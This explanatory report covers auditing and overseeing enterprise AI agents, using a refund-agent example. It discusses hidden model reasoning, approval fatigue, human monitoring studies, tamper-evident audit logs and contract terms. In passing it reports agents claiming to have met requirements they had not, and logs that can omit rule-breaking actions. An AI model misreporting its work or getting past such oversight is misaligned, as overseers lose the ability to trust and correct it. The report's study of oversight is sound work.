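HubSpot says it complies with standards and laws such as SOC 2 (an audit standard for data security), GDPR and HIPAA, and it names PacketLabs as the firm that tested its security by trying to break into the system. But Staufer and colleagues found neither the methods nor the results of that test. A buyer can use a SOC 2 report to check that HubSpot protects customers' data, but not to find out how often an agent follows an outdated policy.

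HubSpot's Breeze automatically chooses the model, using only OpenAI's models. The customer can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use its templates. Staufer and colleagues suggest that this lack of knowledge on both sides "can lead to more robust solutions", but they give no evidence for it. By their own account, the customer becomes responsible for agent-specific safeguards, although it knows least about the model.

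### How much of the reasoning do customers get?

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withheld the full reasoning of their main commercial models from ordinary paying customers:

| Provider | Full reasoning | Readable summary | Encrypted copy | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Only on request, and some customers must first verify their organization | Yes, when OpenAI doesn't store the conversation | Safety, and protection against distillation |
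| Anthropic | No | Yes, but hidden by default on newer models | Yes | Preventing misuse |
| Google | No | Only on request | Yes | None in its guide |

The encrypted copy lets the model continue its earlier reasoning when the harness sends the history back. The customer can store this copy but can't read it. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, including the part the customer never sees.

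The company also has to turn on summaries before a run to be able to read them later. Under the default setting for newer Claude models, the refund agent's log would contain an encrypted block at step 9 and no readable reasoning. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer may not work either, because several recent Claude models can refuse such requests, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*.

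Anthropic uses a second model to write the summaries and says they preserve the key ideas, but a customer can't check this. If the refund agent noticed that the policy was dated last year but decided to use it anyway, a summary might include only that the order was within the 60-day limit, and the engineer would miss the most important part of the agent's reasoning.

The encryption also limits replay. On Anthropic's newest models, editing an earlier message makes any later reasoning fail a check, and the API may reject the request. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes the affected reasoning instead. If an engineer replaces the policy at step 4 and restarts the refund agent at step 9, the reasoning from steps 5 to 8 is lost. The engineer must then remove that reasoning from the unedited comparison runs too, or the experiment will mix the effects of the new policy and the missing reasoning.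 Restarting immediately after step 4 avoids this problem.

The newer Claude models reject any temperature setting other than the default, so a customer can't reduce variation in the output by setting it to zero. An outside investigator with a separate account normally can't continue an agent's run with its original reasoning, because OpenAI and Anthropic tie the encrypted reasoning blocks from their latest models to the customer's account or organization.

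### Why do providers withhold it?

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Full reasoning is especially useful for this because it includes the intermediate steps as well as the answer. OpenAI names distillation as a reason for removing encrypted reasoning when a customer changes organization or moves to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for hiding the reasoning text itself, but doesn't elaborate.

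Anthropic's phrase "preventing misuse" is just as brief. Its API also encrypts some passages for safety reasons, which suggests that raw reasoning can contain material the company doesn't want to release. Another argument for secrecy is that providers who show customers raw reasoning have a motive to train it to look presentable, which could make it less useful for monitoring.

These are good reasons not to send raw reasoning to every customer by default, but they are less convincing when a known customer wants to examine one harmful run by its own agent. A provider could read the reasoning for that run and report what it found, or let an investigator read it under supervision. Customers once had wider access. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* in 2025, Claude 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed the same from Claude 4 in "rare cases" were to contact the sales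 team.

Buyers complain mainly that they can't debug their own systems. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs on his own machine and finding a 600-character signature with no text. He reports that getting the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. The "Extended Thinking" output is a summary, and Anthropic labels it as one, so "not authentic" is a little harsh, but he is right that it isn't a record of what the model wrote.

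Even summaries can be missing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one customer wanted summaries for debugging, and another found that the model often left them out when it called a tool. An agent's tool calls are where a summary would help most. Forum posts aren't enough to tell how common the problem is.

A company that needs the raw chain of thought can run an open-weight model itself, such as one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which return it in full. The company then has to operate the model and accept any difference in quality. Even the full chain of thought may not reveal why the agent acted as it did.

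### What if the model changes?

An agent that a buyer tests in March may be running on a different model by June. This can happen when the platform company requests a model by a general name, such as `gpt-5.6`, which currently points to `gpt-5.6-sol` but could later point to another model. Version pinning, which means requesting a dated version, avoids this.

OpenAI's list of model names includes both `gpt-5.5` and the dated version `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. Newer names such as `gpt-6-astra` have no dated version on the list, so a buyer should ask whether the model behind the name can change. A buyer can pin a dated version only until the provider retires it. The retailer can't pin a model if its platform chooses one automatically, as Breeze does.

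Even with a pinned model, the platform company can rewrite the base prompt, alter a tool's description or change the search ranking. The model provider can adjust its filters or the model that writes the reasoning summaries. In March 2026, one type of reasoning summary began to come back empty on three GPT-5 models. Someone replying in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* confirmed the problem and passed it to OpenAI. A customer reported a similar loss in *Missing Gemini thought summaries*. Neither report suggests that the models had stopped working, so without an alert for empty summaries, a company could lose part of its record and not notice until it needed the missing part.

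The retailer can detect some silent changes by sending the same set of test requests every week. It needs about 135 runs before the change and 135 after to detect a rise in wrong refunds from 2 to 10 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. At 28.53 cents a run, each set of 135 costs about $39. Weekly testing would also produce two or three false alarms a year. The tests can still miss small rises and rare faults, so they don't replace notice from the vendor.

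### Are model developers becoming less open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 questions about how they build, release and monitor their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced or tightened many questions, and they scored four companies for the first time, which averaged 21.5, compared with about 49 for the nine companies they had scored before. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre behind the index.

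But some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. These three matter most to buyers because nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on their models.

Wan and colleagues also found that developers that sell mainly to businesses are more open than the rest. Their index measures different things from the AI Agent Index, which has many blanks for enterprise agents. The business-focused developers lead by the most on questions about training data, computing power and other resources, and the answers would rarely help an engineer investigate a refund. IBM scored highest, at 95 out of 100, yet its watsonx product is one of the four agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a run.

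### What can a buyer ask for in a contract?

Several of the transparency index's questions are still useful to buyers. They ask whether a developer discloses its versioning policy, a log of changes, its process for reporting security incidents, and its policy on legal action against outside researchers who test in good faith. They also cover quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, and which can alter its answers. A buyer could turn these into contract terms, beyond whatever the law already obliges vendors to tell it:

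| Term | What to specify | What it would do for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Log export | Prompts, tool arguments and results, and model versions, in an open format and for a fixed period | Let the retailer read the policy from step 4, even after it leaves the platform |
| Notice of changes | Changes to the model, quantization, base prompt, tools and search, with time to test them | Warn the retailer before a new search ranking goes live |
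| Incident notice | Harmful actions as well as data breaches, with a deadline and a list of affected runs | Let it stop payments if another customer's agent has the same fault |
| Testing rights | A test environment, permission to use outside testers, and protection from legal action | Let it plant an old policy and see whether the agent pays |
| Help with hidden reasoning | A review by the model provider after a serious incident | Show whether the model had noticed the date |

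A vendor will reasonably object to some of these. Logs from shared systems can contain other customers' data, and unrestricted tests can disrupt the service or resemble an attack. A vendor may also need to fix a security hole before it can warn anyone, so the contract could allow urgent changes with notice afterwards.

The last term is the hardest to get, because the retailer's contract is with the platform company, which may have no right to the reasoning either. Notice of model changes is a similar problem, because the platform company can pass on only what its provider tells it. The retailer should therefore ask what the platform company's contract with its provider promises. A small customer may not be able to change either contract, but the answers can still help it choose between vendors.

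The retailer should also test the log export before it signs. During a trial, it can put an old policy in the document store, send a refund request and export the trace. If the policy's text is missing from the export, the retailer couldn't find the error at step 4 after a real failure.

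## How do companies build, run and review agents in practice?

A company that can export its agent's traces still needs people to read them, and must decide how much the agent may do before someone reviews its work. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how companies make that choice, interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and 86 survey responses about agents in production or in a pilot.

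### What had companies built by late 2025?

Three results describe how closely people supervised these agents:

- 68 percent of the agents ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than 5. These figures come from 60 survey answers.
- People checked the output of 74 percent of the agents. This figure comes from 31 answers.
- 15 of the 20 interviewed teams (75 percent) had no formal benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected results. They relied on users' feedback, on monitoring, and on A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the outcomes.

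In the survey by Pan and colleagues, people check 74 percent of agents, but they may be the main check for a smaller share. Respondents could choose several evaluation methods, and 52 percent chose LLM judges. The survey question therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that the 74 percent depend "primarily" on human evaluation.

The refund agent pays at step 9, so a limit of 10 steps would not have prevented the retailer's $480 loss. Having a person check before the harmful step matters more than the number of steps between interventions.

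Teams accepted tight limits because they found reliability the hardest problem. When asked for their top priority, 38 percent of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17 percent chose compliance and 3 percent governance. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used agents that follow steps in an order an engineer set in advance. One such agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, and the model decides only how to carry out each step.

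The insurance agent also shows why teams didn't just wait until an agent had finished and then check its results. A coding agent's team can run tests within minutes, but the insurance agent's team may not learn of a mistake until money is lost or a patient's approval comes late.

Many teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent investigates faults in a production system but can't change anything there, so it writes bug reports for engineers. Other agents make their changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where automated checks run before any change reaches the real system. About half of the surveyed agents serve the company's own employees, who can spot errors before a customer sees them.

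This caution was partly due to the weakness of the models at the time. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested late-2025 models on 150 tasks at a simulated online retailer, and even the best, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of them. GPT-5.2 is now several generations old, so model weakness is much less of a reason to keep runs short, but insurance decisions are still as hard to check.

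The percentages shouldn't be applied to companies in general, because Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and some companies' policies kept them from taking part. Even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 60 answers and about 16 with 31. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

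### Have agents outgrown these limits?

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among the company's own staff. It also reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

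Experienced users of Claude Code gave the agent more freedom. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started stepping in when something looked wrong. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the change may have come from people finding the setting that turns this off.

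In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, while enterprise customers still had to turn it on (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. Having a person intervene every few steps is therefore no longer the normal arrangement for this coding agent.

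It is much less clear whether other business agents have changed as much as coding agents, since code is unusually easy to test. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, a vendor's poll, found that 57 percent of organizations use agents for multi-stage workflows. That doesn't show that these agents have changed as much, because such a workflow can still stop for a person at each stage.

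### Which designs make an agent easier to inspect?

Pan and colleagues conclude from interviews that companies deliberately trade capability for control. They don't measure how many tasks a team gives up, so it is uncertain how much capability is lost with each of the usual design choices.

In a fixed workflow, ordinary software decides the order of the steps and the model works within them. The retailer's version could fetch the order and the policy now in force, have the model read the customer's message, calculate the largest refund allowed, and have the model write a reply. That would put the payment rule back in ordinary code, where an engineer can read it. It would also prevent the error at step 4, because the agent would no longer search for a policy. But customers whose requests don't fit the sequence, such as someone who wants to exchange half an order and return the rest, would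 have to wait for a person.

An explicit plan lets a person object before the agent acts. The refund agent's plan might be to find the refund policy, check the order against it, and pay if the order qualifies. A manager would be right to approve this plan but would still lose $480, because the plan doesn't show which policy the agent will find. A poorly specified plan can also be worse than no plan, as in a study of 10,000 trajectories that Huo and colleagues cite. If the agent needs new approval whenever it changes its plan, it will respond more slowly to what it discovers.

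Narrow tools make a trace easier to read and limit the harm an agent can do. A call to `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount is much clearer than a general command that writes to the payment database. The tool can also refuse any amount above a cap. One team in Pan and colleagues' study gives its agent wrapper APIs, which offer a few operations and hide the production system. With narrow tools, though, an agent can do only what someone has written a tool for, and someone has to maintain those tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which are safe but need configuring for each new capability.

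With staged permissions, an agent gets more autonomy as it proves reliable. It might begin with read-only access, then propose actions for approval, and finally act alone on the types of action it has handled well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent perform a type of action without approval once people have accepted about 95 percent of its proposals for that type unchanged. Irreversible or far-reaching actions always need approval. The rule comes from one practitioner's article, which doesn't test the threshold.

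Stopping for approval can also make an agent lose track of its work. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out none of the 300 actions users had denied, but in a larger set of trials they left 68 of 3,300 approved tasks (about 2 percent) unfinished. One agent made an approved cancellation and then asked again about a second action the user had already approved. One model, GPT-6.1-Sol, accounted for 44 of the 68 unfinished tasks.

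Reversible actions give people time to find a mistake. The retailer could hold each refund for a day and cancel any that fail a nightly check against the current policy. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their money. Such delays are often acceptable inside a company, and 66 percent of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Other actions, such as sending an email, are hard to delay without defeating their purpose.

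For the refund agent, a fixed policy lookup and a capped payment tool look like the best value. They deal with the known fault and still let the model interpret what customers write, which ordinary software does badly.

### Do people notice what they approve?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The number of dangerous commands they stop matters more.

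Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify its automated check, and the testers had less at stake than real developers because they weren't working on their own projects. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a doubtful estimate for ordinary work. The decline within sessions is more credible, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. Some of the decline could still come from faster clickers being more likely to reach 50 prompts.

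Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many rejections probably express a preference rather than the discovery of an error. Still, people seem more willing to judge a few decisions about what they want than a long series of technical commands.

These figures are a problem for the 95 percent rule because if supervisors approve 97 percent of proposals out of habit, almost every type of action will qualify for promotion, including ones the agent handles badly. The retailer could instead slip some refunds it knows are bad into the approval queue, with payment disabled, and measure how many its supervisors reject.

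An approval request also has to give the approver information on which to base a decision. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks and services, recommends showing the evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and avoiding repeated requests that contain little information. The review found no study devoted mainly to how people work with such an agent over a long period. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that when approvals happen in a separate system, the log may keep the decision but lose the evidence behind it. In the refund case, the record should include both the supervisor's answer and the policy text the supervisor saw.

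### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The refund run is hard to review because nothing visibly fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of situation with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks that participants had to run. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

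Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Python beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

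A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Results also improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is still a reason to tell reviewers what they missed.

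Showing people the agent's process can make matters worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary trace. One task was to compare the price of annual and daily aquarium tickets for a family, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

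The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. These are the shares of wrong answers that participants correctly judged:

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers correctly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's actions in order | 39% |
| Citation | The answer with linked evidence and a short account of the process | 52% |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% |

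Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. They would probably accept the refund run for the same reason. But each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for part of the ranking.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. Participants found errors in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Their accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 73, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

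The checklist's green ticks may be one cause. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement still received a tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A refund supervisor would see a tick beside "complies with the refund policy". A listed assumption, such as "the policy dated last year is still in force", would be much more useful because the supervisor would know what to check.

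Other experiments separate how people feel about an AI system from how they use it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that traced a model's claims about research papers to the supporting evidence. They trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its visible reasoning was flawed.

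A better-supported remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this reduces over-reliance, though people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. The supervisor could see the order and the current policy, enter the refund the policy allows, and only then see the agent's proposal. This takes almost as long as handling the request without an agent, so it makes most sense for large refunds and a random sample of small ones.

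### Can a company rely on its reviewers' scores?

People can score a sample of an agent's finished runs instead of approving each action. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, examined how this worked at micro1, a recruitment firm whose agent, Zara, interviews job candidates by voice and video. Zara held about 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 14 batches totalling 2,611 recordings, fewer than 4 in every 1,000 interviews. They marked nine aspects, including delays, the structure of the conversation and whether the video froze.

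Two reviewers who scored interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the combined score, a large gap relative to how widely scores vary between interviews. Batch date alone explained 1.4 percent of the variation in scores, while batch date and reviewer together explained 16.2 percent.

The gap matters because the second reviewer joined partway through. The average score for a batch is roughly

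average score = agent's reliability + Σ (share of batch scored by reviewer × reviewer's severity) + noise

with a strict reviewer's severity counted as negative. When a reviewer who scores 0.79 lower takes over half of each batch, the average falls by about 0.40 even if the agent hasn't changed. At micro1, this almost exactly hid an improvement. The raw scores were flat over the five months, but after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

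Subtracting one number for each reviewer isn't enough to correct for differences in strictness, because those differences vary by type of problem. The second reviewer was much stricter than the first about delays but agreed about frozen video, probably because judging whether a pause is too long is more subjective than spotting a freeze. The second reviewer was also more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2 percent of interviews compared with the first reviewer's 5 percent. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches. They also advise treating a new version of an LLM judge as a new reviewer.

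The agent's reliability also changed when the firm had logged no release. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came around the start of June, seven weeks after the latest logged release. The firm may have changed a setting without recording it, the vendor may have updated the model behind the same name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new scores, the firm could no longer tell whether reliability had changed by as much as the largest effect of any release. The plausible range is 1 to 21 weeks, and most of the change came in a few sudden steps, so five weeks is not a safe interval for other companies to copy.

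A combined score can also hide a serious problem. After the April release, the combined score rose by 0.20 standard deviations while critical failures increased by 4.7 percentage points. In a test version of the agent, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the nine detailed scores barely changed. A review form should therefore keep a question about the run as a whole.

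Support tickets are some independent evidence of the improvement. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The firm evaluated its agent throughout, so there is no period without evaluation to compare with, and it is unclear whether the evaluation caused the improvement.

### A checklist for deployment

Huo and colleagues turn the research on testing and debugging into a checklist for organizations. They support some of its steps with studies and others only with argument. These are the main steps in order, with the evidence for each:

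| Step | What the company does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capture | Record reasoning, tool calls and results in searchable form, and keep them at least until the rollout ends | Good for diagnosis. Full traces made faulty steps easier to find on the TraceElephant benchmark |
| 2. Characterize failures | Review a sample of runs with experts in the business and list the failures that matter most | Partial. Studies find recurring patterns, but mostly in coding and research agents |
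| 3. Set acceptance criteria | Define required rates of correct, safe and compliant behaviour over many runs | Mainly argument. It follows from the fact that runs vary, but Huo and colleagues cite no test of it |
| 4. Stage | Run complete tasks in a copy of the production environment, and decide which actions need review and how to undo them | One suggestive case. Reviewers at micro1 saw a fault in a test version that never reached candidates |
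| 5. Monitor | Set alerts for unusual tool calls and repeated failures, and have experts read a regular sample | Moderate. Warnings during runs helped coding agents, and micro1's agent changed between releases |
| 6. Feed back | Link users' complaints to traces, repair the fault, and save the lesson for later runs | Good in experiments, where feedback on a diagnosed error raised success. Little from companies |

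In the micro1 case in the fourth row, engineers reversed one of the changes under test, but the records don't show whether the reviewers' scores led them to do it. Huo and colleagues also state that faults cost "orders of magnitude" less to fix in staging than in production, but they give no source.

The approval studies suggest requiring approval for only a few decisions in the fourth step, so that the people responsible have time to examine each request. Huo and colleagues also allow for decisions that people review afterwards or leave to the agent.

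When an agent fails during a task, Huo and colleagues recommend trying to recover before rolling back or asking a person to step in. The harness can prompt the agent to reflect and try again, restart it from the faulty step, or insert guidance. Trying recovery first suits a coding agent working in a sandbox. If an agent may already have paid a customer, the harness should first block further payments and check which ones have gone through.

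The sixth step also has a risk, because an agent can save the wrong lesson. If the refund agent concludes from one complaint that it should always refund loyal customers, it will repeat the mistake in later runs. Huo and colleagues advise checking that the agent has improved on similar tasks, and they consider how to audit the changes an agent makes to itself an unsolved problem.

Feedback is useful only if someone has time to act on it. Micro1's reviewers produced findings about every two weeks, but the firm changed the production agent only three times in five months. Critical failures rose for several weeks after the April release before they began to fall. Zhang and Esposito think the firm was probably limited more by its capacity to fix problems than by a lack of information about them, although a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would look the same in the records.

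## What must a company be able to show afterwards, and to whom?

Micro1's reviewers scored interviews to help the firm improve its agent. An auditor who asks about the $480 refund a year later has a different purpose and may need more than a trace that was good enough for an engineer. A trace shows what happened during the run, while an audit trail is a protected record of who or what acted, when, and with what authority. For the refund, the audit trail must also show who asked for the money, which permission let the agent pay, which refund policy was in force that day, and who approved the payment.

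*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of keeping an agent auditable among the companies involved. The agent's developer builds logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected. The deployer protects the logs and sets up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their audit trails consistent, even across company boundaries.

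### The record of one refund

The retailer could record the payment at step 9 like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time and run | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC, with the trace identifier | Harness |
| Who asked | Customer 20817, by chat | Chat system |
| Who gave the agent authority | Head of customer support | Permission system |
| Which agent acted | refund-agent, version 3.2 | The agent's own credential |
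| Action | `issue_refund`, order 5512, $480 | Payment service |
| Permission applied | "Refunds up to $500": allow | Permission system |
| Policy the agent used | 2025 policy, 60-day limit | Trace, step 4 |
| Policy in force | 2026 policy, 30-day limit | Policy register |
| Who approved | Nobody, because only refunds above $500 need approval | Permission system |
| Outcome | Paid, with the payment firm's reference number | Payment service |
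| Evidence | Hash of the full trace | Trace store |

The fault is visible in this record because the two policy entries differ. A trace alone would contain only the 2025 policy, since the agent never retrieved the current one, so another system has to supply the policy in force. The record also shows separately that the agent had permission to pay $480 and that the refund policy didn't allow this customer to receive it.

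Published field lists cover only part of this record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a template for logging requests between agents, with fields for the requesting agent, the receiving agent, the task, the permissions, the outcome and the time. The template has no field for a business rule or an approver. The guide's text calls for logging the authorization token (the digital pass an agent presents to a service), but the template stores only the token's permissions. Storing only the permissions is safer, because anyone who found a live token in the log could use it.

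Under the Kubernetes proposal, the audit record lists each permission rule that a gateway checks. In its example of an agent trying to delete a customer's data, two rules don't match and a final rule, `default-deny`, blocks the request. The proposal says this last entry should have the action "deny", but the example has "allow". An auditor who read only that entry would wrongly conclude that the request was allowed, so a company should test its audit records as carefully as it tests the agent.

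### Who acted, and for whom?

A company can't fill in several of these fields if its agents share an account. Suppose the refund agent, a reporting tool and three employees all use an account called `support-system`. The payment firm's records would then show only that `support-system` paid $480, not whether a person or an agent was responsible. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, which also lets the company suspend that agent without locking out everyone else.

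The agent's identity doesn't show whose authority it was using. A delegated credential names both the agent and the person it acts for:

1. The head of customer support allows the refund agent to issue refunds of up to $500. The permission system records this grant.
2. When a run starts, an identity service gives the agent a token that expires within minutes. It names the head of support as the source of authority and the refund agent as the actor, and it lists the permitted actions.
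3. The payment service checks the token before it pays, and logs both names.
4. If the refund agent asks the fraud-check agent for help, the second agent receives a narrower token. It can read the order but can't make a payment.

RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging tokens, already has one field for the person (`sub`) and another for whoever is acting for them (`act`). The user who delegates to an office assistant is usually also the one who makes the request. But the customer who asks the refund agent for money has no authority to grant it, so the record needs to identify both the customer and the person who delegated to the agent.

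These names don't settle who is to blame. The head of support authorized refunds of up to $500 and may never have considered what would happen if the search returned an old policy.

NIST is working on the same problem, though none of this work is binding on companies. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project to adapt existing identity systems to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft is about how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision. The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which, according to the identity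 consultancy IDMWORKS, covers industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent authentication and identity.

### How a hash chain shows tampering

An engineer who can edit the audit trail could change "2025 policy" to "2026 policy" after a complaint. A hash chain makes such edits detectable because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

Real systems use a function called SHA-256, which is too long to work by hand. This toy version shows the principle:

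hash = remainder of (17 × previous hash + entry number + value) ÷ 997

| Entry | Event | Value | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent retrieves the 2025 policy | 2025 | 0 | 0 + 1 + 2025 = 2026 | 32 |
| 2 | Permission system allows refunds up to $500 | 500 | 32 | 544 + 2 + 500 = 1046 | 49 |
| 3 | Agent pays $480 | 480 | 49 | 833 + 3 + 480 = 1316 | 319 |

If someone changes 2025 to 2026 in the first entry, its hash should be 33, but the log still has 32. If they correct the hash too, the second entry no longer matches. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every later hash, which changes the last one from 319 to 608. Finding a different edit that still gives 319 would be easy with the toy formula, but it is practically impossible with SHA-256.

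The rewritten chain is consistent, so an auditor can detect the change only with a copy of the original 319. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, uses this kind of chain and recommends anchoring, which means regularly copying the latest hash to an outside store that nobody can edit. Anchoring also exposes the deletion of the last entry, which the chain alone would not, because the first two entries still match each other. Someone can still rewrite entries logged since the last anchor without being detected, so hourly anchoring leaves up to an hour of entries exposed.

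The anchor has to be outside the company's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator also runs the protected log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites earlier work on protecting logs, a 1997 report by Bellare and Yee on "forward integrity", which means that someone who breaks into a machine can't forge the entries it made before the break-in.

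### What a hash chain cannot prove

A hash chain can't show that the log is complete or that its entries were true when the harness wrote them. If the refund agent pays twice after a timeout and the harness logs only one payment, the three entries above still match.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that checking signed log entries cannot confirm a claim such as "the agent never exceeded its permissions". If the agent broke a rule and the company left that action out of the log, the signed entries could be identical to those from an agent that obeyed. An auditor can disprove the claim, however, with a single authenticated action that falls outside a complete list of the agent's permissions.

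The paper also reports an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. This is strong evidence for keeping a second record, although an outside log can't catch actions it never observes.

The payment firm keeps its own record of the retailer's refunds, so comparing it with the retailer's record every night would reveal the duplicate payment. No outside firm records which customers' files the agent read, so the retailer would need to log those reads at the database or gateway and keep that log away from the team that runs the agent.

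### Which agents are high-risk in the EU?

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed legal requirements for agents' records, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate category and that the Act's rules for AI systems already cover them. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

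A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a safety component that needs an outside assessment (Annex I of the Act), or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the examples of an agent that screens job applicants and one that decides whether someone can receive an essential service. Paying retail refunds isn't on the list, so the refund agent would normally fall outside these rules.

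That could change if the retailer connected the agent to staff records and had it rate employees by how many bad refunds they cause, because evaluating workers is on the Annex III list. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

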